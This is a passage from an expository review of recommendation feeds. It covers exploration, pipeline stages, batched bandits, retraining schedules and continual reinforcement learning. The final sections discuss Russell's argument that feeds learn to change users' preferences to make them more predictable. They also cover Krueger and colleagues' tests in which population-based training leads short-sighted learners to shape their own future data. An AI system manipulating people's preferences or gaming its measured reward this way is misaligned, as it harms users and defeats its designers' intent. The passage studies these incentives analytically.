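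A version that explored by boosting items with uncertain predictions raised engagement with releases less than a day old by 7.75%. In a control version, the team trained the model to estimate its uncertainty but ignored the estimates when ranking. Engagement with the newest releases still rose by 5.32%, and the margins of error of the two results overlap. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the change in training rather than from exploration. The team could not fully explain the control version's gain.

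### Whether the results reach training

Exploration changes the behaviour of the closed loop only if its results affect later choices. Suppose a company shows random items on 1% of impressions and uses the reactions only to measure its ranker's accuracy. Engineers could discover that the ranker underrates an item, but the next version would underrate it too, because it would be trained without those reactions. Unless someone acted on the measurement, the loop would still be a greedy bandit on the other 99% of traffic. If the company added the reactions to the training data, the loop would become an exploring bandit.

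The table shows how the labels change, assuming that the company retrains its ranker on ordinary traffic in every case.

| Kind of exploration | Component label of the exploring part | System label if results reach training | System label if results serve only evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random impressions | No learning | Exploring bandit | Greedy bandit on the remaining traffic |
| Uncertainty-based choice | Bandit, if its estimates learn from the results | Exploring bandit | Greedy bandit with deviations that teach it nothing |
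| Rule-based lift | No learning | Exploring bandit, but only for items the rule covers | Greedy bandit with a fixed exception |

Adding exploration need not change the ranker's label, because an engineer can fit the same click predictor with the same code whether 0% or 5% of its examples come from random impressions. The exploration can come from a random number generator or a boost for recent posts, neither of which learns. The pipeline as a whole can therefore be an exploring bandit even if none of its components is a bandit. It then meets definitions of reinforcement learning that require exploration, including the one in Gilbert and colleagues' glossary, but it still fails the stricter standard because it does not account for how an item changes the user.

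A small amount of exploration data may also have little effect on a large model. Su and colleagues note that exploration in an experiment typically covers 1% to 5% of traffic, which is often too little to change the distribution of the training data. An ordinary experiment hides even that small effect, because the versions being compared usually train on one shared log. Exploration still supplies all the new data for an item that the ranker never picks. A system that keeps a separate count for each item will use those few views fully, but a neural network that fits millions of other examples at the same time may barely adjust to them.

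To measure how exploration affects learning, Su and colleagues kept separate logs from the usual greedy system and from one that used Thompson sampling. They trained a model on each log and served both without exploration, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on exploration data was less uncertain in its predictions and led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months. This is direct evidence that exploration can improve the next version of a ranker, at least when exploration data make up a large part of its training data.

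### Exploration at a single stage

Suppose the ranker reserves 1% of impressions for an underrated item, but the generators return that item for only one request in ten. The item then gets 10 views a day instead of 100, and correcting its underrating takes 106 days instead of 11. If the generators never return it, no amount of exploration in the ranker will help. Adding random items to the candidates doesn't help either if a greedy ranker puts them all at the bottom.

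*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) illustrates this limit on a deployed platform that shows people previews of comments about titles they might read. Thompson sampling picks ten comments for each request, using separate estimates for eight user groups defined by age and gender. It can pick only comments on titles that an earlier ranker has selected for the user, so the system explores among titles only if that ranker does.

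Pinterest looks for such bottlenecks by counting how many new posts enter and leave each stage. On the page that shows posts related to the one a person is viewing, Gudmundsson and colleagues found that the generators at one time returned new posts about as often as old ones, but the ranker placed most of the new ones too low for people to see. In search, during the same period, new posts were already missing from the candidates, although the team checked a sample of searches and found relevant new posts in the catalogue. Pinterest therefore needed to improve the ranker on the related-posts page and candidate generation in search.

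In their 2021 paper, Hron and colleagues separate the losses at the two stages by splitting the system's regret into two sums over all requests *t*:

R = Σ (r*ₜ − r̃ₜ) + Σ (r̃ₜ − rₜ)

Here r* is the reward of the best item in the catalogue, r̃ is the reward of the best candidate, and r is the reward of the item shown. The left-hand sum is the candidate generators' regret, and the right-hand sum is the ranker's. If the best item has a like rate of 0.15, the best candidate 0.12 and the item shown 0.10, the generators' regret is 0.03 per impression and the ranker's is 0.02, which is the most that improving the ranker could recover.

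Hron and colleagues measured both losses in simulations. In the synthetic data, an item's reward was a weighted sum of its features plus noise. The Amazon data came from product reviews, and the system earned a reward for correctly matching a product category. The ranker could use all the features, but each generator could use only a random subset. The faster models in real pipelines also often use only some of the features. Both stages used either a greedy method or LinUCB, a UCB method for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

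On the Amazon data, most of the regret came from the generators when there were few of them and from the ranker when there were many. More generators supply more candidates, so a good item is more likely to be among them even if each generator is poor. About 10% of the items in this dataset earned a reward, so ten generators that each picked at random from a separate part of the catalogue would supply at least one good candidate about 65% of the time. The number of generators mattered more in this experiment than whether they explored, since greedy generators did about as well as those using UCB.

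The proof that independently trained generators can be as bad as random choice uses small examples built for the purpose. In one, three items have average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One generator covers only the item worth 0.25, and the other covers the remaining two. The features that the second generator can use make the item worth 0.25 look like the exact opposite of the item worth 1. If the company trains this generator on data about all three items, it can't fit both of these rewards and settles on a compromise:

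(1 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

It underestimates the best item at 0.375 and correctly estimates another at 0.5, so it nominates the item worth 0.5. The ranker then chooses between items worth 0.25 and 0.5, and the system earns 0.5. Choosing at random among all three items would earn 0.58 on average.

Exploration could not fix this, because the example assumes that the generator already has data on the reward of every item. The generator fails because its model is too simple to represent all the rewards. Training it only on the two items it covers would solve the problem in this example, but Hron and colleagues built a second example, with four items, in which that approach fails and training on all the items works. Both examples are worst cases in which the catalogue is split in an especially harmful way. They prove that good training at each stage doesn't guarantee a good pipeline, but they don't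 show that real pipelines usually do this badly. Hron and colleagues also tested a method that learns how to divide items among the generators, and it found better candidates than random division in most of their tests.

Two exploring stages can also obstruct each other. Hron and colleagues (2020) describe a deadlock between a generator and a ranker that both use LinUCB. In their example, three items have average rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. One generator always supplies the item worth 0.5, and another must choose between the other two. The ranker already has enough data to estimate all three values accurately, but the second generator has little data so far.

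The deadlock develops as follows:

1. The second generator is unsure about the item worth 0.25, so it nominates that item in order to learn about it.
2. The ranker knows that the item worth 0.5 is better and shows that one instead.
3. The second generator gets no reaction to its nominee and stays as unsure as before.
4. On the next request, it usually nominates the same item again.

The system keeps showing the item worth 0.5 and loses 0.25 on most requests, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of requests. When the generator nominates the item worth 0.75, the ranker shows it and the generator's uncertainty about it falls. This lowers the item's exploration bonus and makes the other nominee more attractive. The problem is worse when the ranker starts with more data.

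The proposed fix passes information from the ranker back to the generator. Whenever a generator's estimate for its nominee is more uncertain than the ranker's, the system replaces the generator's estimate and uncertainty for that item with the ranker's, and changes the generator's other estimates as little as possible. In the example, the generator's estimate for its favourite drops to 0.25, and it starts to nominate the best item. The change takes three lines of code and removed the deadlock in simulations. These tests show that exploring at every stage isn't sufficient if the stages don't share information, but they used only a toy problem and don't measure how common such deadlocks are in large feeds.

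### Training several stages together

Companies can also train several stages towards one reward. *UNEX-RL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Kwai, Kuaishou's short-video app with over 100 million users. Each stage has its own reinforcement learning agent. Like Kuaishou's retention policy, each agent sets the weights that combine other models' predictions, and so controls which videos its stage passes on. All agents receive the same reward, which counts a user's later viewing until they leave the app.

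The agents act in a fixed order, so if an early agent changes its weights, the next agent receives different videos and faces a situation that is not in the log. Ordinary methods for training several agents still reuse the logged situations. Zhang and colleagues instead replay the request through saved copies of the pipeline's models, so a change at one stage alters what the later stages receive during training.

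In a live test with agents in the two ranking stages, daily viewing time was 0.953% higher than with a method that searches for one fixed set of weights per stage, and 0.558% higher than with a single reinforcement learning agent in the last ranking stage. In a simulation, giving each stage an independent agent did worse than using one agent alone, which fits the finding of Hron and colleagues that good components can perform badly together.

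The test measured the benefit of coordination, not of exploration, and the live system had no agent for candidate generation. But the design brings the label for the components closer to the label for the whole system. The agents in the two ranking stages optimise one long-term reward together, so "reinforcement learning" describes their joint behaviour even by the stricter standard. The models that predict likes and viewing time are still supervised.

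### Measuring the benefit over months

Exploration often looks bad in ordinary experiments because users see less certain recommendations now and any benefit comes later. Leakage also shrinks the difference between the test and standard versions. If the test version helps a new video find its audience, the video becomes available to users of the standard version too.

Su and colleagues dealt with this by splitting both users and videos. For example, 5% of users see only one set of 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users see only a different set. This keeps exploration as intense as if everyone explored the whole catalogue. One group used the usual system. In the other, the company reserved places for new and little-seen videos, and a dedicated generator found them. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these places, and the team counted only its success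 after that.

With exploration, 119.4% more videos gained over 100 positive reactions within seven days, and 58.5% more gained over 1,000. Over three months, 53.8% more videos had over 10 million positive reactions. Exploration therefore found videos with very large audiences, as well as many with small ones.

To link this to user satisfaction, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test in which they hid a random part of the catalogue from each person. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time, roughly in proportion to the reduction in the number of videos that could find an audience. They infer that increasing the number of such videos would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but the test removed established videos as well as new ones, and losing a favourite may lower satisfaction more than gaining an unfamiliar video raises it.

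They also tested Thompson sampling in the ranker alone. In a six-week test, positive reactions to videos less than three days old rose by 2.55%, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. In a test with split catalogues, the number of videos that gained more than 100 later reactions rose by 5.33%, compared with 119.4% for reserved places. The amounts of exploration may have differed, but the stage probably mattered too, because sampling in the ranker can help only videos that the usual generators have found, while reserved places have their own generator and carry a new video through the whole pipeline.

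Results from Pinterest's related-posts page are similar. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that giving the candidate generators a separate pool of new posts increased engagement with under-explored posts by 16.92%. The impression-based bonus added 3.12%, and a more advanced bonus added another 5.32%. The largest gain, 18.52%, came from giving the ranker better information about new posts, such as content descriptions that don't depend on past clicks. This reduces the need for exploration because the ranker can judge a new post from its content.

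To measure how many extra visits new posts bring in, Pinterest compares users who see only older posts with users who also see new ones. It first removes posts at random so that both groups have equally large catalogues. Pinterest decided against splitting the catalogue for experiments, partly because users who can see only a small part of it have a worse experience. The extra visits from new posts grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere between 2024 and 2025. Pinterest was improving both its models and its exploration during that time, so the growth reflects their combined effect.

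### Whether varied users can replace exploration

Differences between users can sometimes make deliberate exploration unnecessary. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* proves that when there are two items and users vary enough, a greedy learner can match the best exploring methods up to a constant factor. Its regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of requests.

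The proof assumes that each item's expected reward is a weighted sum of the user's features, or a simple function of such a sum, and that users arrive independently of one another. It also requires what the paper calls covariate diversity. Whatever the system currently believes, each item must look best to some users, and those users must differ enough for the system to learn every weight. The probability of choosing each item is then at least

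λ₀ / x²ₘₐₓ

where λ₀ measures the variety among users and xₘₐₓ limits the size of their feature vectors.

Suppose half the users have a feature of +1 for liking sport and half have −1 for disliking it, and this feature alone determines which of two videos suits them. Any error in the weights that lowers a video's predicted appeal to sports fans raises it for everyone else, so half the users still see the video and the system can correct the error. But if the model also includes a baseline appeal that is the same for all users, a low baseline estimate can lower the prediction for both groups, and then nobody sees the video. Item B had this kind of low estimate, so the theorem would not have covered it.

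The condition is harder to meet with a large catalogue, because a billion videos can't each be the apparent favourite of a sizeable share of users. If there are more than two items, or not enough variety, the paper guarantees success only with some probability.

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) allows any number of items and replaces the assumption about users with small random noise, added to features that an opponent may have chosen in the worst possible way. If one shared set of weights determines every item's reward, the greedy method learns well without any initial data, because each view provides information about all the items. If every item has its own weights, the method needs a warm start, meaning some initial observations of each item. With too few initial observations, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of requests.

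A feed probably lies between these cases. A ranker can estimate a new cooking video's appeal from other cooking videos, as with shared weights, but it can learn what makes this video better than the others only from views of the video itself. The warm start that Kannan and colleagues require is in effect a small amount of initial exploration, and its size doesn't grow with the number of later requests. But new videos arrive constantly, so a feed would have to keep providing warm starts.

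Later work added support for greedy learning where these conditions hold. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, with enough variety in the data, the greedy method almost matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* reports that in an experimental bandit comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, the greedy method did better than a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400 of 524 datasets. The datasets came from fields such as medicine and language, and probably few of them resemble a feed with a vast and changing catalogue.

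*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* gives an exact condition for problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns. Greedy learning succeeds if knowing the true reward of any inferior item reveals that it is inferior. For example, if a system knew that the like rates of two items added up to 0.22, learning that one was 0.10 would reveal that the other was better, at 0.12. Feeds rarely have such information. For contextual bandits, the paper concludes that success seems to require both varied contexts and a reward formula with a fixed set of parameters. If the system can assume only that similar situations bring similar rewards, greedy learning fails on almost all problems, although the chance of getting stuck may be very small.

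A company usually can't tell in advance whether its users vary enough for greedy learning to work. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* therefore proposes Greedy-First, which starts without exploration and regularly tests whether each item has had sufficiently varied views. If the test indicates that greedy learning is failing, Greedy-First switches to a standard exploring algorithm. The same code could produce a greedy bandit at one company and an exploring bandit at another because their users differ.

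## How often the system retrains

Exploration can correct a ranker's weights only once a new version has learned from the results. Some companies release new versions months apart, others seconds apart. This interval doesn't determine whether a system uses supervised or reinforcement learning. People may associate faster updates with reinforcement learning partly because a feed that responds to a click within seconds seems to be learning.

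### Fresh inputs and new weights

A ranker's prediction depends on its inputs, such as a person's recent clicks, and on its weights, the numbers learned in training. A change in either can change the feed. Suppose a ranker predicts the chance that someone will like a cooking clip by starting at 5% and adding 3 percentage points for each cooking clip they liked among the last ten clips they watched. The table shows one person's evening.

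| Time | Cooking clips liked among the last ten | Points added per liked clip | Predicted chance of a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 pm | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| 8:10 pm | 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 8:40 pm | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| 9:00 pm, after retraining | 1 | 2 | 7% |

Between 8:00 and 8:40, the feed fills with cooking clips and then moves away from them, but the ranker stays the same. The person's clicks are inputs to a fixed rule, so no learning has taken place. At 9:00, the company installs a version trained on more recent reactions, in which each liked clip adds only 2 points, so the prediction drops although the person's history hasn't changed.

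Clearing the history would show the difference between the two changes. If it were cleared at 8:10, the prediction would return to 5%, and nothing from the evening would remain in the ranker. If it were cleared after 9:00, the new weight would remain and would apply to everyone, including people who hadn't opened the app.

Some systems also store a summary of each person's history and refresh it on a separate schedule. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Yandex in which a small model processes the latest events at every request, while a large model summarises up to 8,192 past events in advance. The system recomputes the summary when the person clicks an ad, and once a week for everyone else. In the paper's tests, using summaries five days old reduced the design's improvement in click prediction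 by 0.38 points, and using a six-month-old version of the large model reduced it by 3.40 points.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than fresh summaries, but they compare periods of very different lengths. On average, the system lost about 0.08 points per day with old summaries and about 0.02 with old weights. Old summaries may therefore do more harm over a week, and old weights more over half a year.

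A model can still need new weights when its inputs are fresh. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of an ad ranker but refreshed users' histories before each prediction. The ranker's advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. (In a separate comparison, its prediction error was about 0.8% lower than that of the model it replaced.) The team therefore fine-tunes the deployed model every day on the latest three days of data.

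### Documented schedules

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that optimizing the freshness of the training data improved predictions only slightly, much less than adding a valuable feature or choosing the right kind of model. The most valuable features recorded the past behaviour of the user or the ad, so some fresh information probably reached the model through its inputs.

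*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance later built around frequent updates. It updates parts of the same live model on different schedules, sending new embeddings for users and items about once a minute and new weights for the shared neural network once a day, when traffic is lowest. The embedding updates require little data transfer because only a small share of the embeddings changes in any short period. The shared weights change slowly, so they can be updated less often.

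Liu and colleagues tested different update intervals by replaying a week of ad clicks published by the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on five days of data and updated it during the other two. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without updates, AUC was about 79.4%. It rose to 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly ones. Updating every five hours therefore produced most of the gain, and halving the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added very little.

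A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models gave far larger gains, between 14% and 18% in AUC on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't say how old the comparison model's weights were, so the size of these gains is hard to interpret.

Some production systems described in 2025 and 2026 retrain daily, and others weekly or monthly. According to ZenML, a software company that summarises published accounts of AI systems, Netflix trains its foundation model for recommendations from scratch every month and fine-tunes it daily, partly to add new titles. At Snap, the models in *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) learn weekly from recently completed experiments. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that its engineers retrain and redeploy every day. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) also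 describes daily training, but the current version of the main ranker stays frozen and only an added component learns from that day's data.

Retraining at shorter intervals requires choosing how long to wait for a reaction. In *CS3* (2026), waiting, training and releasing new weights usually takes less than an hour in total, and often about 30 minutes. The recommender in *Sona Technical Report* (2026) receives new weights every ten minutes, but it waits at least 15 minutes to match people's actions with what they saw, so a like can't affect the weights immediately. In *Memory Layer* (2026), updated embeddings reach the live model in about 20 seconds instead of about five minutes.

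The measured benefit of such speed varies widely. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) compared a model updated every ten minutes with one left without updates for an hour. The second model's AUC was lower by 0.19%, 1.29% and 2.24% on three datasets. The largest loss was on Criteo data, where Liu and colleagues had found a gap of less than half a percent over two days.

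These replay tests measure how well a model keeps up with a changing world. The tested models hadn't chosen the ads in the logs, so they weren't learning from the results of their own choices. Weather models also improve with newer readings, even though their forecasts don't affect the weather. So benefiting from fresh data isn't evidence that a system is doing reinforcement learning.

### How few updates a bandit needs

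The theory of batched bandits is about how much reward a learner loses if it can update only a few times. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) divides T choices between two options into M batches. Choices within a batch can depend only on results from earlier batches, so M batches allow M − 1 updates. The learner never uses its results if M is 1, and updates after every choice if M equals T. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to any number of options, K.

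Gao and colleagues prove that, for the best method in the worst case, regret grows roughly as

√K × T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table gives the second factor for a million impressions. It leaves out constants and logarithmic terms, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| Batches | Updates | Exponent of T | Second factor for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 10,000 |
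| 3 | 2 | 0.571 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.533 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.516 | about 1,250 |
| No limit | After every impression | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The first update reduces this factor a hundredfold, and after four updates it is only 25% above the limit. The number of batches needed to get close to the limit grows only as log log T, which is below 3 for a million impressions. Making regret grow only logarithmically when one option is clearly the best is a stricter goal, and the number of batches it requires grows roughly as log T, which is about 14 here.

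The methods behind these results explore on purpose. They show all remaining options equally often, drop the clearly inferior ones after each batch, and in the last batch show only the option that has performed best so far. Each batch is longer than the one before. With three batches and a million impressions, the formula puts the updates after roughly 2,700 and 139,000 impressions. Gao and colleagues show that adapting the update times to the results would hardly improve on such a fixed schedule.

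A few good updates can produce more likes than many poor ones. In the earlier example, items A and B have like rates of 10% and 12%. Suppose a feed shows each item 5,000 times, updates once, and then shows the one with the higher observed like rate for the remaining 990,000 of a million impressions. Showing A during the test loses 100 likes compared with showing B. There is about a 0.07% chance that A does better in the test by luck, which adds an expected loss of about 14 likes. The greedy loop that got stuck on A would lose about 20,000 likes over the same million impressions, even if the company retrained it every hour.

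These guarantees assume that each option's average reward never changes, that the learner knows the total number of choices in advance, and that a choice doesn't affect later rewards. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) extends the theory to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and to adversarial bandits, where rewards may change arbitrarily. But a feed constantly receives new items, and people's tastes change, so a plan that makes four updates and then stops would soon be out of date.

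When the data do change, a company can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait until performance drops. *When to Retrain* (2026) found that a fixed schedule was more robust when a new model took a long time to reach users. The results also changed when the models made small updates after every example, so the best timing for large retrainings depends on what the model learns between them.

### Whether slow retraining makes a feed supervised

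Clinical trials inspired the work of Perchet and colleagues. A new drug may go through only two, three or four rounds of testing, and the results of each round influence which patients get which treatment in the next. Researchers treat this as a bandit problem despite the long gaps between rounds. By the same reasoning, a feed that is retrained monthly on reactions to the items it chose is still a batched bandit, although a greedy one if it doesn't explore. Its ranker is a supervised component however often the company retrains it.

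A short retraining interval also doesn't make the training method reinforcement learning. The recommender in *Sona Technical Report* gets new weights every ten minutes, but it trains by predicting the next token in users' records and by imitating a ranking model's scores. Kuaishou's system for live-stream advertising, described in *TAGR* (2026), trains its recommendation model continually on incoming data but runs policy optimisation only intermittently, when it samples the model's own suggestions and optimises them against a reward model.

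In batched bandit theory, the important distinction is between one batch and more than one. With one batch, no result can affect a later choice. Perchet and colleagues note that exploration in the last batch is pointless because the learner can never use the information. If a company never retrains its ranker, every impression is in the last batch. Retraining hourly instead of monthly changes how fast the system corrects or compounds its errors, but at either rate it learns from the results of its own choices.

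A system that is never retrained can still have a closed feedback loop. Suppose a company freezes a ranker's weights but gives it each post's current like rate as an input. The feed can then promote a post that does well and drop one that does badly. A simple bandit keeps the same like rates as its learned estimates, although one could also call them inputs to a fixed rule. A post with an unlucky start could also get stuck, as item B did. A system avoids learning from its own choices only if their results stay out of both its weights and its stored estimates of items.

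The answer can also depend on what the feed is learning about. The table shows roughly how many times the system retrains during the life of three kinds of item, using invented but plausible lifetimes.

| Item and lifetime | Monthly | Daily | Hourly | Every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live stream, 2 hours | Rarely any | Rarely any | 2 | 12 |
| News story, 2 days | Rarely any | 2 | 48 | 288 |
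| Song, 3 years | 36 | 1,095 | 26,280 | 157,680 |

With daily retraining, most live streams end before reactions to them can change any weights, so retraining can neither correct nor reinforce an early mistake about them. The feedback loop for those individual streams is open. But the system can still learn about the streamer or the topic, which can close the loop at that level. If it wrongly estimates that cooking streams are dull, it will show fewer of them the next day and collect less evidence against that estimate.

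How fast users change also matters. If someone takes up gardening, a ranker with fixed weights can pick up the new interest from their viewing history. But if people who watch gardening clips start to respond to them differently, say because spring has ended, the relation between history and response has changed, and the ranker needs new weights. Monthly retraining may be fast enough for a slow change in taste but miss a short-lived craze.

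### Agents that never stop learning

Some researchers think the speed of retraining matters less than whether learning ever stops. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a problem continual reinforcement learning if "the best agents never stop learning". They define an agent as any rule that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for the next action. To define when an agent is learning, they choose a set of simpler policies, called a basis, and treat learning as switching among its members, so a continual learner never settles on one.

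The answer depends on the basis. If the basis contains all possible settings of a ranker's weights, the ranker in the evening example switched once, at 9:00. If it contains all fixed orderings of the catalogue, the ranker also switched at 8:10 and 8:40, and could keep switching forever with frozen weights. Abel and colleagues prove that one can describe any agent as searching over infinitely many different bases. They say the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because designers decide what the system can represent and how it updates, and they give a neural network's weights as an example. Engineers also use the weights as the basis when they say that a feed with frozen weights isn't learning.

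The definition also covers some supervised learning. Abel and colleagues describe a classifier that earns +1 for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one. If the data keep changing enough that the best classifier never stops updating, the problem counts as continual reinforcement learning. A spam filter could qualify, so endless updating doesn't distinguish feeds from ordinary supervised systems.

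Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) apply this definition in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They criticise what they call the train-then-fix approach, in which engineers train an agent, freeze it and retrain it once its performance has fallen too far. They argue that an agent should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal after deployment and can't find an optimal fixed policy with the resources it has. Their examples include recommenders, because these systems still observe engagement after deployment.

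A policy that works today may not work later, for four reasons. The agent's own actions can change its environment, as when repeated suggestions change a user's preferences. The environment can also change on its own, as with the seasons. People may revise the agent's goals. Finally, the agent may meet situations that its training never included. All four plausibly apply to a large feed, which is a strong reason not to freeze the recommendation model's weights.

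The experimental evidence for continual learning is narrower. Abel and colleagues tested two Q-learning programs in an environment that switched at random among ten versions. The program that kept updating its estimates with a constant step size did better than the one whose step size shrank to zero. Behdin and colleagues found that a frozen policy failed to control a pendulum as its joint rusted, while a policy that kept learning could still control it. Both experiments compare continual learning with learning that stops, so they don't show how much a feed would gain from learning continually instead of retraining daily.

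One of the paper's main cases from industry is Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, its expected reward is

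0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method that needs data from the current policy, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect new user reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. YouTube instead reweighted old logs to correct for the difference between the policy that produced them and the one being trained. Cursor has since used live training for Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version every five hours.

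The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions. Cursor compared the new model with the old one, not with the same method on a slower schedule, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of frequent updates, although Behdin and colleagues present it as a benefit of agents that never stop learning. They also describe the reward as covering a single step, which would make Cursor Tab closer to a contextual bandit than to full reinforcement learning, however often it updates.

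Behdin and colleagues also consider the objection that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them. They accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule, and that it can count as continual learning if the system itself triggers it. But they argue that people usually decide when to retrain, which limits the system to what those people notice and understand.

For a recommendation pipeline, this objection depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose one company retrains its ranker every night with an automatic job, and at another an engineer starts the same job by hand. The two feeds would behave identically, so they would be classified the same way under Abel and colleagues' definition, which depends only on how histories lead to actions. Behdin and colleagues would count only the automatic job as part of the agent's own learning. The difference becomes visible when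 the engineer delays an update because of a news report or a complaint that isn't in the log. The engineer is then part of the learner, which fits Lambert's remark that engineers decide on the updates.

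## Outer loops and the incentive to change users

The engineers who decide when to retrain a feed usually also decide which version to keep, after comparing how people responded to each. This is an example of an outer loop, which is any process, automatic or human, that selects among models or settings by their measured results after deployment. An outer loop can select for effects that a ranker's own training does not reward. For example, training a ranker only on single clicks gives no weight to whether a post brings someone back next week. But if a team keeps whichever ranker has the highest weekly return rate, it may select one that brings people back by changing what they want.

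### Russell's argument, premise by premise

Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms already learn to alter users' minds to increase their reward. He starts from the premise that these algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He thinks changing users' preferences achieves this better than showing them what they already like, because a feed can reliably find items that a more predictable user will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

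| Premise | Does it require a learner that counts later reward? |
|---|---|
| The algorithm maximises clicks | No, although "maximises" could refer to the next click or to all future clicks |
| Recommendations can change what people like | No, this is a claim about people |
| More predictable people click more | No, this is also a claim about people |
| The algorithm learns to make people predictable because this brings more clicks | Yes, unless an outer loop judges versions by their later results |

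Predictable users do not necessarily click more, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Suppose Ana clicks on half the political posts she sees and half the sports posts, while Ben clicks on 90% of the political posts and 10% of the sports posts. Averaged over the two topics, both click on 50% of posts. But a feed that has learned their tastes can show Ben only political posts and get clicks on 90% of them, while Ana clicks on only 50% of posts whichever topic it shows her. The feed would therefore gain if Ana became more like Ben.

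A myopic ranker might accidentally make Ana's tastes resemble Ben's, if the political posts she likes also sharpen her tastes. Its training would not reward that change, because it ignores the later clicks those posts bring. Russell's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for an ordinary click predictor. It could follow for YouTube's policy gradient generator, whose training counted several hours of later viewing, or for Kuaishou's retention policy, whose training took the next visit into account.

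Some readers accept that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes but doubt that current feeds do. Changing what people want is hard, so any gain from it might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. A feed can also raise later clicks without changing anyone's preferences. If it introduces someone to a new YouTube channel, they may click on the next ten videos because they now know the channel exists. Others point out that Facebook experimented with a form of Q-learning for its notifications, which suggests some planning ahead, though a myopic bandit might have done as well.

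### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a learner designed to be short-sighted can act as if it planned ahead. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A feed can cause it by changing what a person clicks on, or by driving some people away and leaving users who are easier to predict. The shift can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

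Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. They call it "revealed" if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if the learner would not. They say the learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If sports fans are easier to predict than a feed's other users, there is an incentive to drive the others away, whatever algorithm the company uses. A myopic ranker's training hides this incentive because it doesn't account for who comes back. An outer loop that compares rankers' accuracy after a month may reveal it. Even then, the system may not pursue it, perhaps because nobody can predict which posts drive people away. Someone can doubt that the system will pursue the incentive, because of noise or easier gains, and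 still agree that the incentive is present.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers at each step. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it makes the first number exactly 0 at the next step and therefore easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to reduce its error later.

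The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, with an agent playing against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is

r = (1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. However, an agent that always defects loses half a point per round, while one that always cooperates breaks even. The researchers trained the agent with a policy gradient method and a discount factor of 0, so it should defect every time.

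With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop around the same learners. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The copies keep everything the best learners have learned, and the method randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though their loss and reward were unchanged.

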